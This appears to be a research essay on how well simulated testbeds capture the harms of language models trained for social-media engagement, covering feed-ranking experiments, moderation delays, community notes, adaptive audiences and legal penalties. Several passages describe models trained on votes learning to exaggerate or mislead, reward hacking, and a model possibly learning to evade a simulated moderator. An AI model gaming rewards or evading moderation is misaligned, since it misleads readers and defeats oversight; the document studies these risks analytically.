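Field experiments can show whether a change in ranking affects people. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Gauthier and colleagues later ran a similar experiment on X without the company's help, paying 4,965 users to keep to one type of feed for seven weeks in 2023. Some had been using the chronological feed, so the experiment could also measure the effect of switching the algorithm on.

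The other two experiments used browser extensions to rearrange people's feeds as they loaded. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms. For one week, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, over six months around the 2024 election. Some favoured posts with qualities such as compassion or appeal to both parties, and one added reliable news.

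| Experiment | Participants | Change to the feed | Engagement | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users | Algorithm off | Lower | No detectable effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206 X users | Algorithm on | +0.14 SD | More conservative on current issues by 0.12 SD |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 3,759 X users | Algorithm off | −0.06 SD, possibly chance | No detectable effect |
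| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 X users | Fewer hostile posts | No significant change | 2.1 points warmer to opponents |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 X users | More hostile posts | No significant change | 2.5 points colder to opponents |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of three platforms | Five prosocial rankings | Facebook −0.37 min/day, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | Polarization lower by 0.027 SD |

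SD means standard deviation, and points are on a 0-to-100 warmth scale. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on polarization, meaning hostility between parties, from switching the feed in either direction.

The difference between switching an algorithm on and switching it off matters for testbeds, because switching it off doesn't recreate a platform that never had one. People who tried the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, and a chronological feed shows whatever the user follows. Gauthier and colleagues found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had just spent seven weeks with the algorithm than in those of people who had not. Guess and colleagues' null result is therefore weaker evidence that ranking is harmless than it may appear. An alternative explanation is that people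 who choose a chronological feed react differently from those who keep the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

Piccardi and colleagues show that the mix of posts has an effect even when people stay on the algorithmic feed, though their 95% intervals run from about 0.2 to 4.1 points for the warmer group and 0.2 to 4.8 for the colder one. Stray and colleagues found an average effect of 1.5 points on the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. This effect is small, but the study altered feeds only on desktop computers. A ranking that favoured constructive posts had no clear effect, while a version that also demoted insults and outrage had one, though the two rankings' effects were not statistically distinguishable. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences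 on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations.

X users spent more time on the platform with the alternative rankings, so X's own algorithm was not maximising their time there. A company's feed is an imperfect attempt to maximise engagement, so a testbed that selects perfectly for engagement would be unrealistic. The effect of changing a ranking may also depend on when researchers measure it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a switch to a chronological feed and finds that retweets fall by 1.5 per user on average but rise in about a third of months.

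All four experiments changed what some readers saw while authors kept writing for everyone else. Stray and colleagues note that their design could not capture what would happen if journalists, politicians and other authors adapted to a new ranking, and they expect the benefits to be larger if that happened. Authors in judge-scored testbeds do adapt, but to a reward that involves no ranking algorithm. Even combined, the two kinds of study cannot show how authors would adapt to a new ranking, because neither observes an author learning from the reach that a ranking algorithm provides.

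### How leaving out ranking can bias a testbed

Some arithmetic shows when the omission matters. Let h be the share of posts that a probe flags, and suppose that a flagged post gets on average r times as many views as an unflagged one. The share of all views that go to flagged posts is

**h × r / (h × r + 1 − h)**

Every judge in El and Zou's testbed sees every post, so r is in effect 1. The table applies other values of r to their largest result, Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%.

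| r before training | r after training | Share of views before | Share of views after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.7% | 4.8% | 2.9 times |
| 2 | 2 | 3.3% | 9.1% | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 2.9 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.7% | 9.1% | 5.5 times |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 1.5 times |

If ranking favours or penalises flagged posts by the same factor throughout training, the testbed gets the level of exposure wrong but the relative increase nearly right. The upper-bound reading depends on the relative increase, so a constant ranking bias is not a serious problem for it. The reading fails if that factor rises with training, for example because the model moves from dull errors that nobody notices to dramatic ones that draw replies. It becomes too pessimistic if the new errors make people press "not interested".

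Evidence from live feeds gives reasons to expect both. The amplification of angry political tweets on Twitter suggests that r could exceed 1 for divisive falsehoods, in which case a testbed would understate people's exposure to them. Heavy penalties for negative reactions tend to lower r, as does the lower score for repeated posts by one author, which limits what a company gains by having a model write in bulk. For a dry but wrong number in a news summary, r may be close to 1, since few readers would react to the number.

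A second bias is in h itself. A model that trains on reach would learn to write whatever the weights reward, and the flagged rate might end up well above or below 4.79%. Researchers could roughly gauge this effect without building a whole platform. They could ask each judge how likely the reader is to like, reply, share, press "not interested" or report, instead of asking for one vote, and then train separate models under several sets of weights. The judges' estimates would need calibration against human data for each action, which is difficult for rare actions such as reports. If the flagged rate rose only when replies counted heavily, the result would apply mainly to platforms that reward replies.

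## Content moderation and other safeguards left out of testbeds

El and Zou's testbed has no moderators. Live platforms can remove a post, label it or suspend its author, so they probably have less harm than the testbed. But moderation can also make the proportional increase in harm from training larger than it was in the testbed.

### What a post has to get past

The table follows the false post about the factory fire through a typical set of safeguards. Platforms combine them in different ways, and several can act at once.

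| Safeguard | What it might do | Views it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's rules and refusals | Refuse to write the post, or to train a model for the purpose | All |
| Checks at posting | Remind the author to check the casualty figure | All |
| Automated classifiers | Block the post or send it for review | All, or only later ones |
| User reports | Bring the post to the platform's attention | Later ones |
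| Human review | Decide whether the post breaks a rule | Later ones |
| Demotion | Show the post in fewer feeds | Later ones |
| Labels and community notes | Put a warning or correction next to the post | Later ones, by making them less harmful |
| Account penalties | Restrict or ban the author | Those of future posts |

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* that labels and accuracy reminders work only if users are motivated to respond to them. Content removal and bans don't need users' cooperation, but they raise concerns about censorship.

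Demotion is hard for outsiders to study because a demoted post stays online. In Tech Policy Press' *The Need to Make Content Moderation Transparent*, researchers who had worked with Meta's data on the 2020 US election call the ability to "invisibly control access to information" an unchecked power. Meta did not extend the collaboration that gave them the data.

El and Zou encountered only one of these safeguards, when OpenAI's service blocked fine-tuning of gpt-4o-mini on election content. They report no similar constraint on training for sales or social-media engagement.

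The block depended only on the subject of the training material, regardless of its accuracy, so it would also have stopped someone from training an honest campaign writer. It also covered only models that OpenAI hosts. Anyone can download Qwen and Llama and train them without asking the provider, and El and Zou trained both on campaign statements. A company could have trained any of the three models for likes without being blocked at this stage.

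### Counting views instead of posts

A count of removed posts is a poor guide to how much exposure the removals prevented, because most of a post's audience may already have seen it. A better measure is

**share of harmful views prevented = share of harmful posts caught × share of their views still to come**

Suppose a platform catches 60% of harmful posts, each at the point when half of its eventual views have arrived. The platform then prevents

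**0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30**

or 30% of harmful views. Catching only 30% of the posts, but before anyone saw them, would work just as well. Catching 90% of them after nine-tenths of their views would prevent only 9%.

The calculation assumes that the caught posts would have drawn as many views as the missed ones. If the caught posts would have drawn twice as many, the platform prevents 37.5% of harmful views, so moderators can prevent more of these views by reviewing the fastest-growing posts first.

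In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) estimated how much engagement post removals prevented on Facebook. They tracked public posts from news providers in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and built a model to predict each post's eventual engagement. For posts that disappeared, they compared this prediction with the engagement the post already had. Removals were rare, and they prevented only 24–30% of the removed posts' predicted engagement. If a platform caught 60% of harmful posts at that speed, it would prevent about 14–18% of the engagement with harmful posts.

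Engagement differs from views, and a news publisher's posts may gather their audience faster than a private user's. Estimates of what removals prevent also depend on when researchers last saw the post. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), an earlier study of Facebook, probably overestimated this effect because a post could have stayed up for up to 24 hours after its last recorded observation.

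Edelson told Northeastern University (2025) that moderation on Facebook "doesn't have much impact on user experience because it happens too late". This is a fair conclusion about the removals in the study, which looked at posts that had appeared and then vanished. It doesn't cover posts that Facebook blocked before publication or demoted without removing.

### How long illegal posts stay up

Official EU data also suggest long delays in removing posts. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms submit records of their moderation decisions to a public database. Truong and colleagues took the 2024 records in which five platforms had classified a post as illegal, and calculated the time from publication to removal. They estimated an average delay by fitting an exponential curve, which assumes that a post has the same chance of removal on every day it remains online.

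| Platform | Records | Estimated average delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

Truong and colleagues simulated how these delays affect exposure, using about 10,000 users who reshared posts through a network based on Twitter data. Removal cut the amount of illegal content in circulation by at least 95% when the average delay was under nine hours. With a one-day delay, it cut views of illegal content by about 60%. Removal after more than 46 days had almost no effect on the amount in circulation.

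These delays may be a poor guide to how platforms treat disinformation. Truong and colleagues left out decisions that platforms attribute to breaches of their own terms rather than to illegality, which make up more than 99% of the total. An exaggerated casualty figure is usually legal, so the analysis would normally exclude its removal. The YouTube average also mostly reflects copyright cases, which made up 92% of its records. For illegal hate speech, the estimated delay was 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok.

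Much of the delay seems to come before anyone notices the post. For 2024, most platforms reported median response times under 24 hours after a notification. Faster human review would therefore help less than earlier detection. The database can't show how often detection fails completely, because it contains only posts that platforms eventually acted on.

Facebook loosened its moderation standards in early 2025, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's Content Takedowns Take So Long They 'Don't Matter Much', Researchers Find*. It probably now catches a smaller share of the posts it would once have removed. By the formula above, this would have little effect on views if those removals would have come late anyway.

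### Community notes

A community note is a correction that users write and attach to someone else's post. On X, other contributors rate a note's helpfulness, and these ratings determine whether it appears. Weibo, a Chinese platform, has a similar system called Weibo Annotations, but the company reviews each submission itself.

Notes have the same timing problem as removals. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research on X in which notes reduced the sharing of misleading posts, but delays in displaying the notes limited the reduction. The paper also cites evidence that the comments around a correction can weaken its effect, and that hostile replies may discourage people from writing more corrections.

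Fan and colleagues' own data cover 42,853 Weibo annotations over three years. An annotation's quality was almost unrelated to the number of likes, comments and reposts it received (correlation 0.068). In one example, an evidence-based correction got nine likes while an unsupported accusation got thousands of interactions. The study had no view counts, so it can't rule out that some good annotations got little engagement because few people saw them. But the result suggests that corrections compete for attention under much the same pressures as the posts they correct.

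Weibo has tried to increase the supply of annotations. Since May 2025, it has paid 5 to 50 yuan for eligible ones that pass review, and in October 2025 it added labelled responses from companies. A testbed of community notes would therefore have to model the people who write the notes, what they gain and how soon readers see the notes.

### Three ways moderation can change a testbed result

A filter that catches the same share of every kind of harmful post changes the level of harm but not the relative increase, as a constant ranking bias does.

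A filter that catches some errors more often than others can make the increase larger or smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that training leaves Qwen's original errors as common as before and adds a new kind. The table shows how many harmful posts get through per 100 written.

| Filter | Before training | After training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66 | 4.79 | 2.9 times |
| Catches 50% of all errors | 0.83 | 2.40 | 2.9 times |
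| Catches 80% of old errors, 20% of new ones | 0.33 | 2.84 | 8.5 times |
| Catches 20% of old errors, 80% of new ones | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.5 times |

Every filter reduces harm, but the one that misses most of the new errors makes the relative increase about three times as large as it was without a filter. The testbed's increase therefore isn't necessarily an upper bound just because moderation removes harmful posts and never adds them. Treating it as an upper bound also requires evidence that moderators catch the errors a model learns at least as well as the ones it already made.

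Real moderation also acts faster on some kinds of content than on others. On TikTok, Truong and colleagues estimated an average delay of one day for illegal content that endangers children and 54 days for fraud. Whether moderators catch an invented number depends largely on what they compare the post with. Software that reads only the post can't tell that 80 deaths should be 78, but encouragement to do something dangerous is often visible in the wording. A platform might therefore catch much of the unsafe encouragement in El and Zou's testbed but very little of the disinformation.

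Filters of this kind act on finished posts. A predictable penalty also affects what the author or model writes next. If El and Zou had removed every flagged draft before the vote, rejection fine-tuning would have trained the model only on winning drafts that passed the filter. The model might have become more accurate, or learned to exaggerate without using numbers, which their probe doesn't detect.

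Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, found that models trained for reward in simulated settings learned to follow the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose. Adding a simulated moderator could therefore make a testbed more realistic but also teach the model to evade that particular moderator.

### Simulating moderation with language models

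Some simulations do include moderators. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026) ran each conversation between simulated users twice, once without moderation and once with it. The two runs had the same users, topics and random choices, so any difference came from the moderation. Software scored every message for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the moderator acted on messages that scored above 0.6.

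The results depend heavily on how toxic the simulated users are, which the prompt largely determines. Fidone and colleagues tested three prompts on a model without the usual safety restrictions. When the prompt didn't mention toxic language, only 0.03% of messages would have triggered moderation, so moderation would have looked almost pointless. When the prompt explicitly allowed toxic language, the share rose to 27.43%, which would have made moderation look essential. A third prompt told the model to decide based on the user's personality and the context, and gave 8.12%. They chose this one because its toxicity scores came closest to those of real Reddit comments.

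In the full runs, the moderator sent some offenders a warning tailored to their personality. The version that let the moderator choose the tone reduced total toxicity by about 8% on average over five runs, compared with about 2% for a standard warning. Fidone and colleagues conclude that personalised warnings work better, but the tailored version's reduction was significant at the 5% level in only one run.

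The strictest policy banned users after their second toxic message. It cut total toxicity by roughly half, but it also removed 45% of all messages, many of them harmless. Deleting 45% of messages at random would have cut total toxicity by about 45% too, so most of the reduction came from having fewer messages. Some of the lost messages are an artifact of the simulation. When a message was missing from the moderated run, so were the simulated replies to it, whereas a person would probably have replied to something else.

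### When other users fill the gap

*If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much this matters. The researchers simulated users with statistical rules instead of a language model, and fitted the rules to 819,952 Italian posts and retweets about COVID-19 vaccines. After 186 simulated days, they banned the five accounts that a detection method ranked as the worst spreaders of low-quality content. They then compared the outcome with the usual retrospective estimate, which takes a finished record without bans and deletes those accounts' later activity.

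The retrospective estimate for the best detection method was that a ban would cut the daily share of low-quality content by 7.5 percentage points. When the ban took effect during the simulation, the share fell by only 5.9 points, because the remaining users reshared low-quality content from other sources. This replacement content offset about 21% of the expected reduction, and about 12% with the second-best method. Two methods picked the wrong accounts, so the expected reduction was small to begin with.

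The estimate depends on the simulated users having a fixed level of activity, whatever is in their feeds. When a favourite source disappears, they go on sharing other things, whereas real users might post less, leave the platform or follow the banned account elsewhere. The general point still seems sound, and it applies to testbeds too. Researchers who simply delete the posts a moderator would have caught from a testbed's output will tend to overstate what moderation achieves.

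### Fact-checking among simulated users

*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested fact-checking on a simulated network that started with 50 users and grew as it ran. About a tenth of the news posts were false. In one version, users could write and rate community notes. In another, a separate language model checked posts and took down those it classified as false with at least 90% confidence. A hybrid version combined the two and lowered the threshold to 70% for posts with notes.

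According to the abstract, all three measures reduced the spread of false content and raised engagement, but the detailed figures are less consistent. The table gives the number of likes, shares and comments on false posts, with their proportion of all engagement in brackets. For GPT-4o, the table uses the version of the separate checker without web search.

| Model playing the users | No fact-checking | Community notes | Separate checker | Hybrid |
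|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 149 (2.3%) | 125 (1.3%) | 736 (4.8%) | 395 (2.9%) |
| GPT-4o | 12 (3.4%) | 35 (3.0%) | 374 (5.1%) | 249 (3.4%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 (3.3%) | 0 (0%) | 349 (2.5%) | 12 (0.1%) |

Engagement with false posts rose in six of the nine moderated versions because engagement rose overall. Community notes did best. With all three models, they lowered the share of engagement that went to false posts.

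Fact-checking probably did not cause the general rise. In the version with Claude and a separate checker, the checker caught none of the false posts, yet total engagement was 12 times as high as without fact-checking. The simulated users may have reacted to the instructions that came with the fact-checking condition, or engagement may vary a lot between runs.

False news also spread no faster than true news when there was no fact-checking, contrary to well-known findings about people. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training makes them less likely to share doubtful claims. If so, the simulated users were already preventing some of the spread that moderators would otherwise have to prevent, and the simulation can't show how much moderation would achieve among less cautious people.

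### Testing simulated policies against a real platform

Researchers have begun to use simulations to choose moderation policies. *PolicySim* (2026) describes a system that searches for effective platform interventions by testing them on simulated users before deployment. Such a search could settle on a policy that works only because of a quirk in the simulated users. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) takes a useful precaution by comparing its simulated users with three hateful cascades (chains of reshared posts) and a harmless one from Bluesky.

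Fan and colleagues tested this more directly, using five changes Weibo had made to its annotation system. They asked language models whether measures such as the number of annotations and contributors would rise, fall or stay about the same after each change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for 12 human forecasters, though there were only 40 questions.

Fan and colleagues also had models set the parameters of a simulation, adjusted it to match the first 10 or 30 days after each change, and used it to forecast the following weeks. The forecasts barely tracked the daily figures, with average correlations between −0.10 and 0.16. They therefore recommend using such forecasts for monitoring and for exploring scenarios, and basing operational decisions on data observed on the platform.

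## Audiences and authors who adapt and have something to lose

El and Zou simulate readers with gpt-4o-mini, which compares two posts at a time with no memory of the posts it liked before, so a trick that wins votes in the first comparison works just as well in the thousandth. Real readers remember who misled them, get bored, and pick up new tastes from what they see around them. They can also lose money or their health by believing a falsehood, and its author may lose customers or a lawsuit.

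### Why an effect measured once may not last

Economists know this problem from Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Lucas argued that a statistical relationship estimated under one government policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when they expect a different policy. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied the machine-learning version of the problem in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

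The news page from the first section could run into the same problem. Suppose its accurate posts get 50 likes each and its first exaggerated post gets 80. The owner concludes that exaggeration adds 30 likes and exaggerates every post from then on. The result in the second round depends on the readers.

| | Round 1 | Round 2: readers don't change | Round 2: readers grow wary | Round 2: readers come to expect drama |
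|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate post | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Exaggerated post | 80 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Gain from exaggerating | +30 | +30 | −10 | +50 |

A fixed simulated audience always produces the result in the second column. If readers are wary, an owner who copies the last round's winner may never settle on either accuracy or exaggeration. The owner exaggerates until readers distrust the page, posts accurately until they trust it again, and then goes back to exaggerating.

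An owner who changes course gradually would settle somewhere in between. Let s be the share of the page's posts that exaggerate, and suppose that the gain shrinks steadily as s grows:

**gain per exaggerated post = 30 − 40s**

The gain reaches zero at s = 0.75, so the owner has no reason to go beyond 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point stable, because the choice is the best response to the behaviour it produces. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if people react weakly enough to the model and the training objective is smooth and strongly convex.

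A stable point isn't necessarily a good one, even for the author. The page's average number of likes per post is

**50 + s(30 − 40s)**

At s = 0.75 this is 50, no more than the page would get by always telling the truth. The owner could get at most 55.6, by exaggerating 37.5% of posts. But at 37.5%, an owner who looks only at the latest figures would see a gain of 15 likes per exaggerated post and would exaggerate more often.

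So even readers who learn may leave a lot of exaggeration in place. A testbed with a fixed audience overstates the amount, because it would push the share to 100%. If readers instead come to expect drama, the share does go to 100%, and the testbed's only error is to understate how much the author gains.

### Do tactics wear out?

Clickbait is the usual example of a tactic that stopped working, but its history is hard to interpret. Upworthy's monthly audience shrank by almost half between November 2013 and January 2014, according to press reports at the time. Readers may have tired of its headlines, but Facebook had also changed its ranking in December to favour what it considered higher-quality articles, which could explain the whole drop. Upworthy's randomised headline tests allow a cleaner check. If readers were tiring of a headline style, its advantage within these tests should have shrunk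 from month to month.

The data on AI-generated video is better. In *Scale over Preference*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a channel where about 30% of uploads were AI-generated videos, on a Chinese platform with over 400 million daily users. Several of the researchers work for Kuaishou, a short-video company. In 47,288 matched pairs of viewings, people were 7.6 percentage points less likely to watch past a minimum time when the video was AI-generated than when it was human-made. Creators who used AI made up for this by posting more.

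When the supply of AI videos rose, the typical new AI video got fewer views. It isn't clear that viewers' learning caused the drop. Average engagement per viewing across the channel hardly changed as supply grew, which suggests that viewers were not getting more tired of what they saw. The ranking algorithm seems to have spread limited attention over more videos and given less of it to the less popular kind. A judge-scored testbed also can't show this effect, because each post competes with only one other, however many similar posts the model has written.

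### AI labels and text that people can't identify

People engage somewhat less with a post if they know an AI system made it. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2026) analysed TikTok posts after the platform introduced rules on disclosing AI-generated content, and ran eight experiments. Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, a summary for marketers, reports 7–8% fewer likes, based on 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. People felt less connected to creators who used AI, partly because they assumed the creators had made less effort. The effect disappeared when the AI tool looked difficult to use.

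Other evidence mostly agrees. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes experiments in which identical content drew less engagement when it had an AI label, though the drop was smaller for content that AI had only enhanced. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment with over 1.8 million consumers, in which disclosing that an influencer was artificial reduced link clicks and video plays.

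*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok. Engagement varies so much between posts that this comparison could easily miss a 7% difference. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research in which labels that only stated a post's AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it.

A label would probably make little difference to El and Zou's comparisons, because both posts would carry it. It matters more when a model competes with human authors, who need no label. An author can also avoid the label's penalty by not disclosing AI use. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found no label on 58% of the AI content in one sample from TikTok and 41% in another, and *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) warns that lower engagement could discourage disclosure. Partial labelling can also mislead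 readers. In one experiment cited by *Unspectacular Feed*, labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the false claims accompanying them, but more receptive to false claims with human-made images.

Without a label, people are poor at recognising AI text. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked 4,600 people to judge self-descriptions such as dating profiles, and participants did about as well as if they had guessed. They relied on misleading cues, taking first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author. The study used older models, and text from today's models is unlikely to be easier to spot. Undisclosed AI writing doesn't necessarily reduce engagement either. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) found that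 AI-assisted LinkedIn posts received slightly more engagement.

Whether people believe an image is AI-generated may matter more than whether it is. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues showed 2,870 people in the UK the same news article with either an agency photograph or a closely matched AI image. With no credit or label, 47.2% of those who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8% of those who saw the AI image. The type of image made little difference to how many people signed up for the outlet's newsletter. But people who believed they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even when the image was a real photograph.

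Adena and colleagues conclude that these beliefs drive behaviour. Their experiment randomised the images but not the beliefs, and they asked about the image only after people had decided whether to accept the newsletter. People who already distrusted the outlet may have been more likely both to refuse the newsletter and to suspect the image.

Readers who can't recognise AI text can't learn to avoid it in general, but they can learn to avoid an account that keeps misleading them if they find out that they were misled.

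### What happened to Grok's replies

X's chatbot, Grok, answers in public when users tag its account, so everyone in the thread knows that the replies come from a machine. In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 such threads from March to early October 2025. They compared Grok's replies with people's replies in the same thread, leaving out the opening post, which usually gets the most attention. Grok's replies drew 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer responses.

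Migliarini and colleagues suggest that Grok's neutral tone and lack of social identity make people willing to question it but not to give it social approval. Their data can't separate these explanations from others, because Grok's replies differ from people's in purpose as well as authorship. A correct answer to a question often needs no response, and few people reply to a reference tool. The comparison also couldn't hold the wording constant, unlike Carney and colleagues' experiments.

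The gap in responses may also come partly from how the researchers found the threads. They searched for Grok's replies and traced each conversation upwards. The most common thread had three turns, typically a post, a user's question to Grok and Grok's answer. In such a thread, the question always has at least one response, which is Grok's answer, while the answer may have none. Human replies would therefore get more responses on average even if users didn't care whether a person or Grok wrote them. This problem doesn't affect the small gap in likes.

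The study is weak evidence about how readers would treat a model trained for engagement, because Grok answered questions under its own name, while El and Zou's models had instructions to aim for likes and posted without a name.

### Learning to express outrage

Authors also learn from their audiences, and some learn to express more outrage. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) analyzed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users, using software to detect moral outrage. They define it as anger, disgust or contempt at a moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. When a user's outrage got twice the usual number of likes and shares on one day, their model predicted that the user would express 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted.

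The effect was small, and smaller still for people who had been tweeting longer. Users seem to have responded to getting more reward than they expected. They expressed more outrage after their outrage had earned more likes and shares than in the previous week, so an audience that was always equally generous might gradually lose influence.

To test cause and effect, Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 240 people on an imitation of Twitter. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect likes. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and participants chose them more often over time. Participants whose feed had consisted mostly of outrage already preferred the outraged tweet on their first choice, before they had received any likes.

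El and Zou's models learn from votes, much as these participants learned from likes, but they never see what other authors post, so they can't pick up norms from a feed. A feed may also give people a distorted picture of those norms. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that people overestimate how outraged people who post are, which inflates their beliefs about how hostile the group's norms are. In a field experiment on Bluesky around the 2024 US election, described by Northwestern University (2026), engagement-based ranking increased the outrage users saw and made them worse at judging social norms.

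These findings suggest a loop in which ranked feeds make outrage look normal, authors post more of it, and the feeds then have more outraged posts to choose from. But a rising payoff would mean that readers reward a given outraged post more than they would have a year earlier, and none of these results shows that. Brady and colleagues also raise the possibility that people go on expressing outrage after they have tired of feeling it. If so, an audience could be losing interest without the number of outraged posts falling.

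Feedback can also push authors the other way. In a study reported in *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit* (Dolan, 2026), users who received downvotes posted more but softened their tone. Ceylan and Wood (2026) argue in *From likes to trusts* that feedback about trust reduces misinformation, and that interventions are unlikely to last if they ignore the rewards on social media. El and Zou's audience can only express a preference for the other post, not disapproval or distrust.

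### Readers with something to lose

Simulated readers lose nothing by believing a falsehood, and real readers often don't either. Someone who believes that the bomb in Quetta killed 80 people when it killed 78 is no worse off, so the missing stakes are probably a minor flaw in El and Zou's social-media task. They matter more in the sales task, because a customer who buys a useless product has lost money and may return it, write a bad review or never buy from the seller again. El and Zou's simulation and their test with human shoppers both end when the customer chooses, so a misleading pitch counts as a complete success if the customer chooses it.

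Even engagement from real people can be a poor measure of whether a post achieves what its author wants. In an experiment described by Columbia Business School, Donati and Song randomly showed about a million Facebook users different comments below posts by a racial justice organisation. Hostile comments led to more clicks, comments and reactions. In a separate survey experiment with 5,000 people, those who saw mostly negative comments were less supportive of the organisation and less likely to donate.

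The two results come from different people in different settings, so they don't prove that the same readers clicked more and gave less. But they suggest that if a charity trained a model on engagement, the model could learn to provoke the charity's critics, and the charity could lose money as a result. In a testbed that measures only votes, that model would look like an improvement.

### What a falsehood costs its author

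An author who cares only about money profits from a falsehood if

**extra revenue > probability of a penalty × size of the penalty**

The penalty can be a fine, a ban or the loss of customers. El and Zou's testbed has no such penalty, so even the slightest advantage in votes makes the behavior worthwhile.

Real authors can end up paying much less than the penalty against them. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Teami, a company that had paid celebrities to promote its teas on Instagram. The FTC alleged that Teami had claimed without evidence that its teas caused weight loss and fought cancer. The judgment was for $15.2 million, the total sales of the products in question, but the FTC suspended all but $1 million, about 7% of those sales, because the company couldn't pay more. The FTC also sent warning letters to ten of the influencers.

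Penalties can also come late. The Australian influencer Belle Gibson built a business on an invented story of treating brain cancer with diet, and reportedly earned about A$420,000. In 2017 a court fined her A$410,000 for false claims about giving proceeds to charity, and the authorities were still trying to collect the fine years later.

The law also treats El and Zou's three tasks differently. American advertising law applies to sales pitches but not to campaign statements, and courts have struck down several state laws against false campaign speech. A politician who lies about a rival risks a defamation suit, but one who invents an unemployment figure mainly risks displeasing voters. A news page that gets a casualty figure slightly wrong would rarely face a legal penalty, though people who live near the scene may stop trusting it.

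Some authors have almost nothing to lose. EMARKETER's *TikTok’s AI-created health content raises new risks for platform users* summarises a Guardian investigation into videos of AI-generated doctors. The videos spread debunked claims about the causes of cancer, and one avatar recommended a product that the Guardian could find no evidence of. The top videos averaged about 2.5 million views. An invented doctor has no medical licence or patients to lose, and whoever runs the account can try to open another if the platform bans it. Some of the avatars resembled real doctors, whose reputations may suffer instead of the author's.

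The simulated authors in El and Zou's testbed are most like real authors who are anonymous, hard to sue, and paid for attention or a single sale. They are least like pharmaceutical companies and established newspapers, which can lose a great deal from one false claim and usually have people who check for false claims. The local news page is somewhere in between.

But a company with a lot to lose can still behave like the authors in the testbed if it automates its posts. The model that writes them learns only from engagement figures, which don't reflect a fine or a lawsuit that may come two years later. The threat of a penalty changes what the model writes only if it leads someone at the company to check the posts or add accuracy to the training objective.

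## Scale, networks and rare viral posts

In El and Zou's testbed, 20 simulated readers see each post, and each reader chooses once. A post on a deployed platform competes with an enormous number of others. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (Steel, Ruths and colleagues, 2025) estimated that people posted about 269 million times on TikTok on one day in April 2024. Viewers there also see how others have reacted, pass posts on and keep commenting for months. Researchers can add simulated readers to a testbed fairly cheaply, but that alone doesn't reproduce the competition between posts or the ways viewers influence each other.

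### Twenty personas, one model

Because one model plays all 20 readers, their mistakes may not cancel out as those of 20 people would. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent readers that would carry as much information:

**effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)**

Here k is the number of readers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. An error is a departure from what the human audience would choose, so agreement about a post that people really do prefer doesn't count against the panel. For 20 readers with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is

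**20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9**

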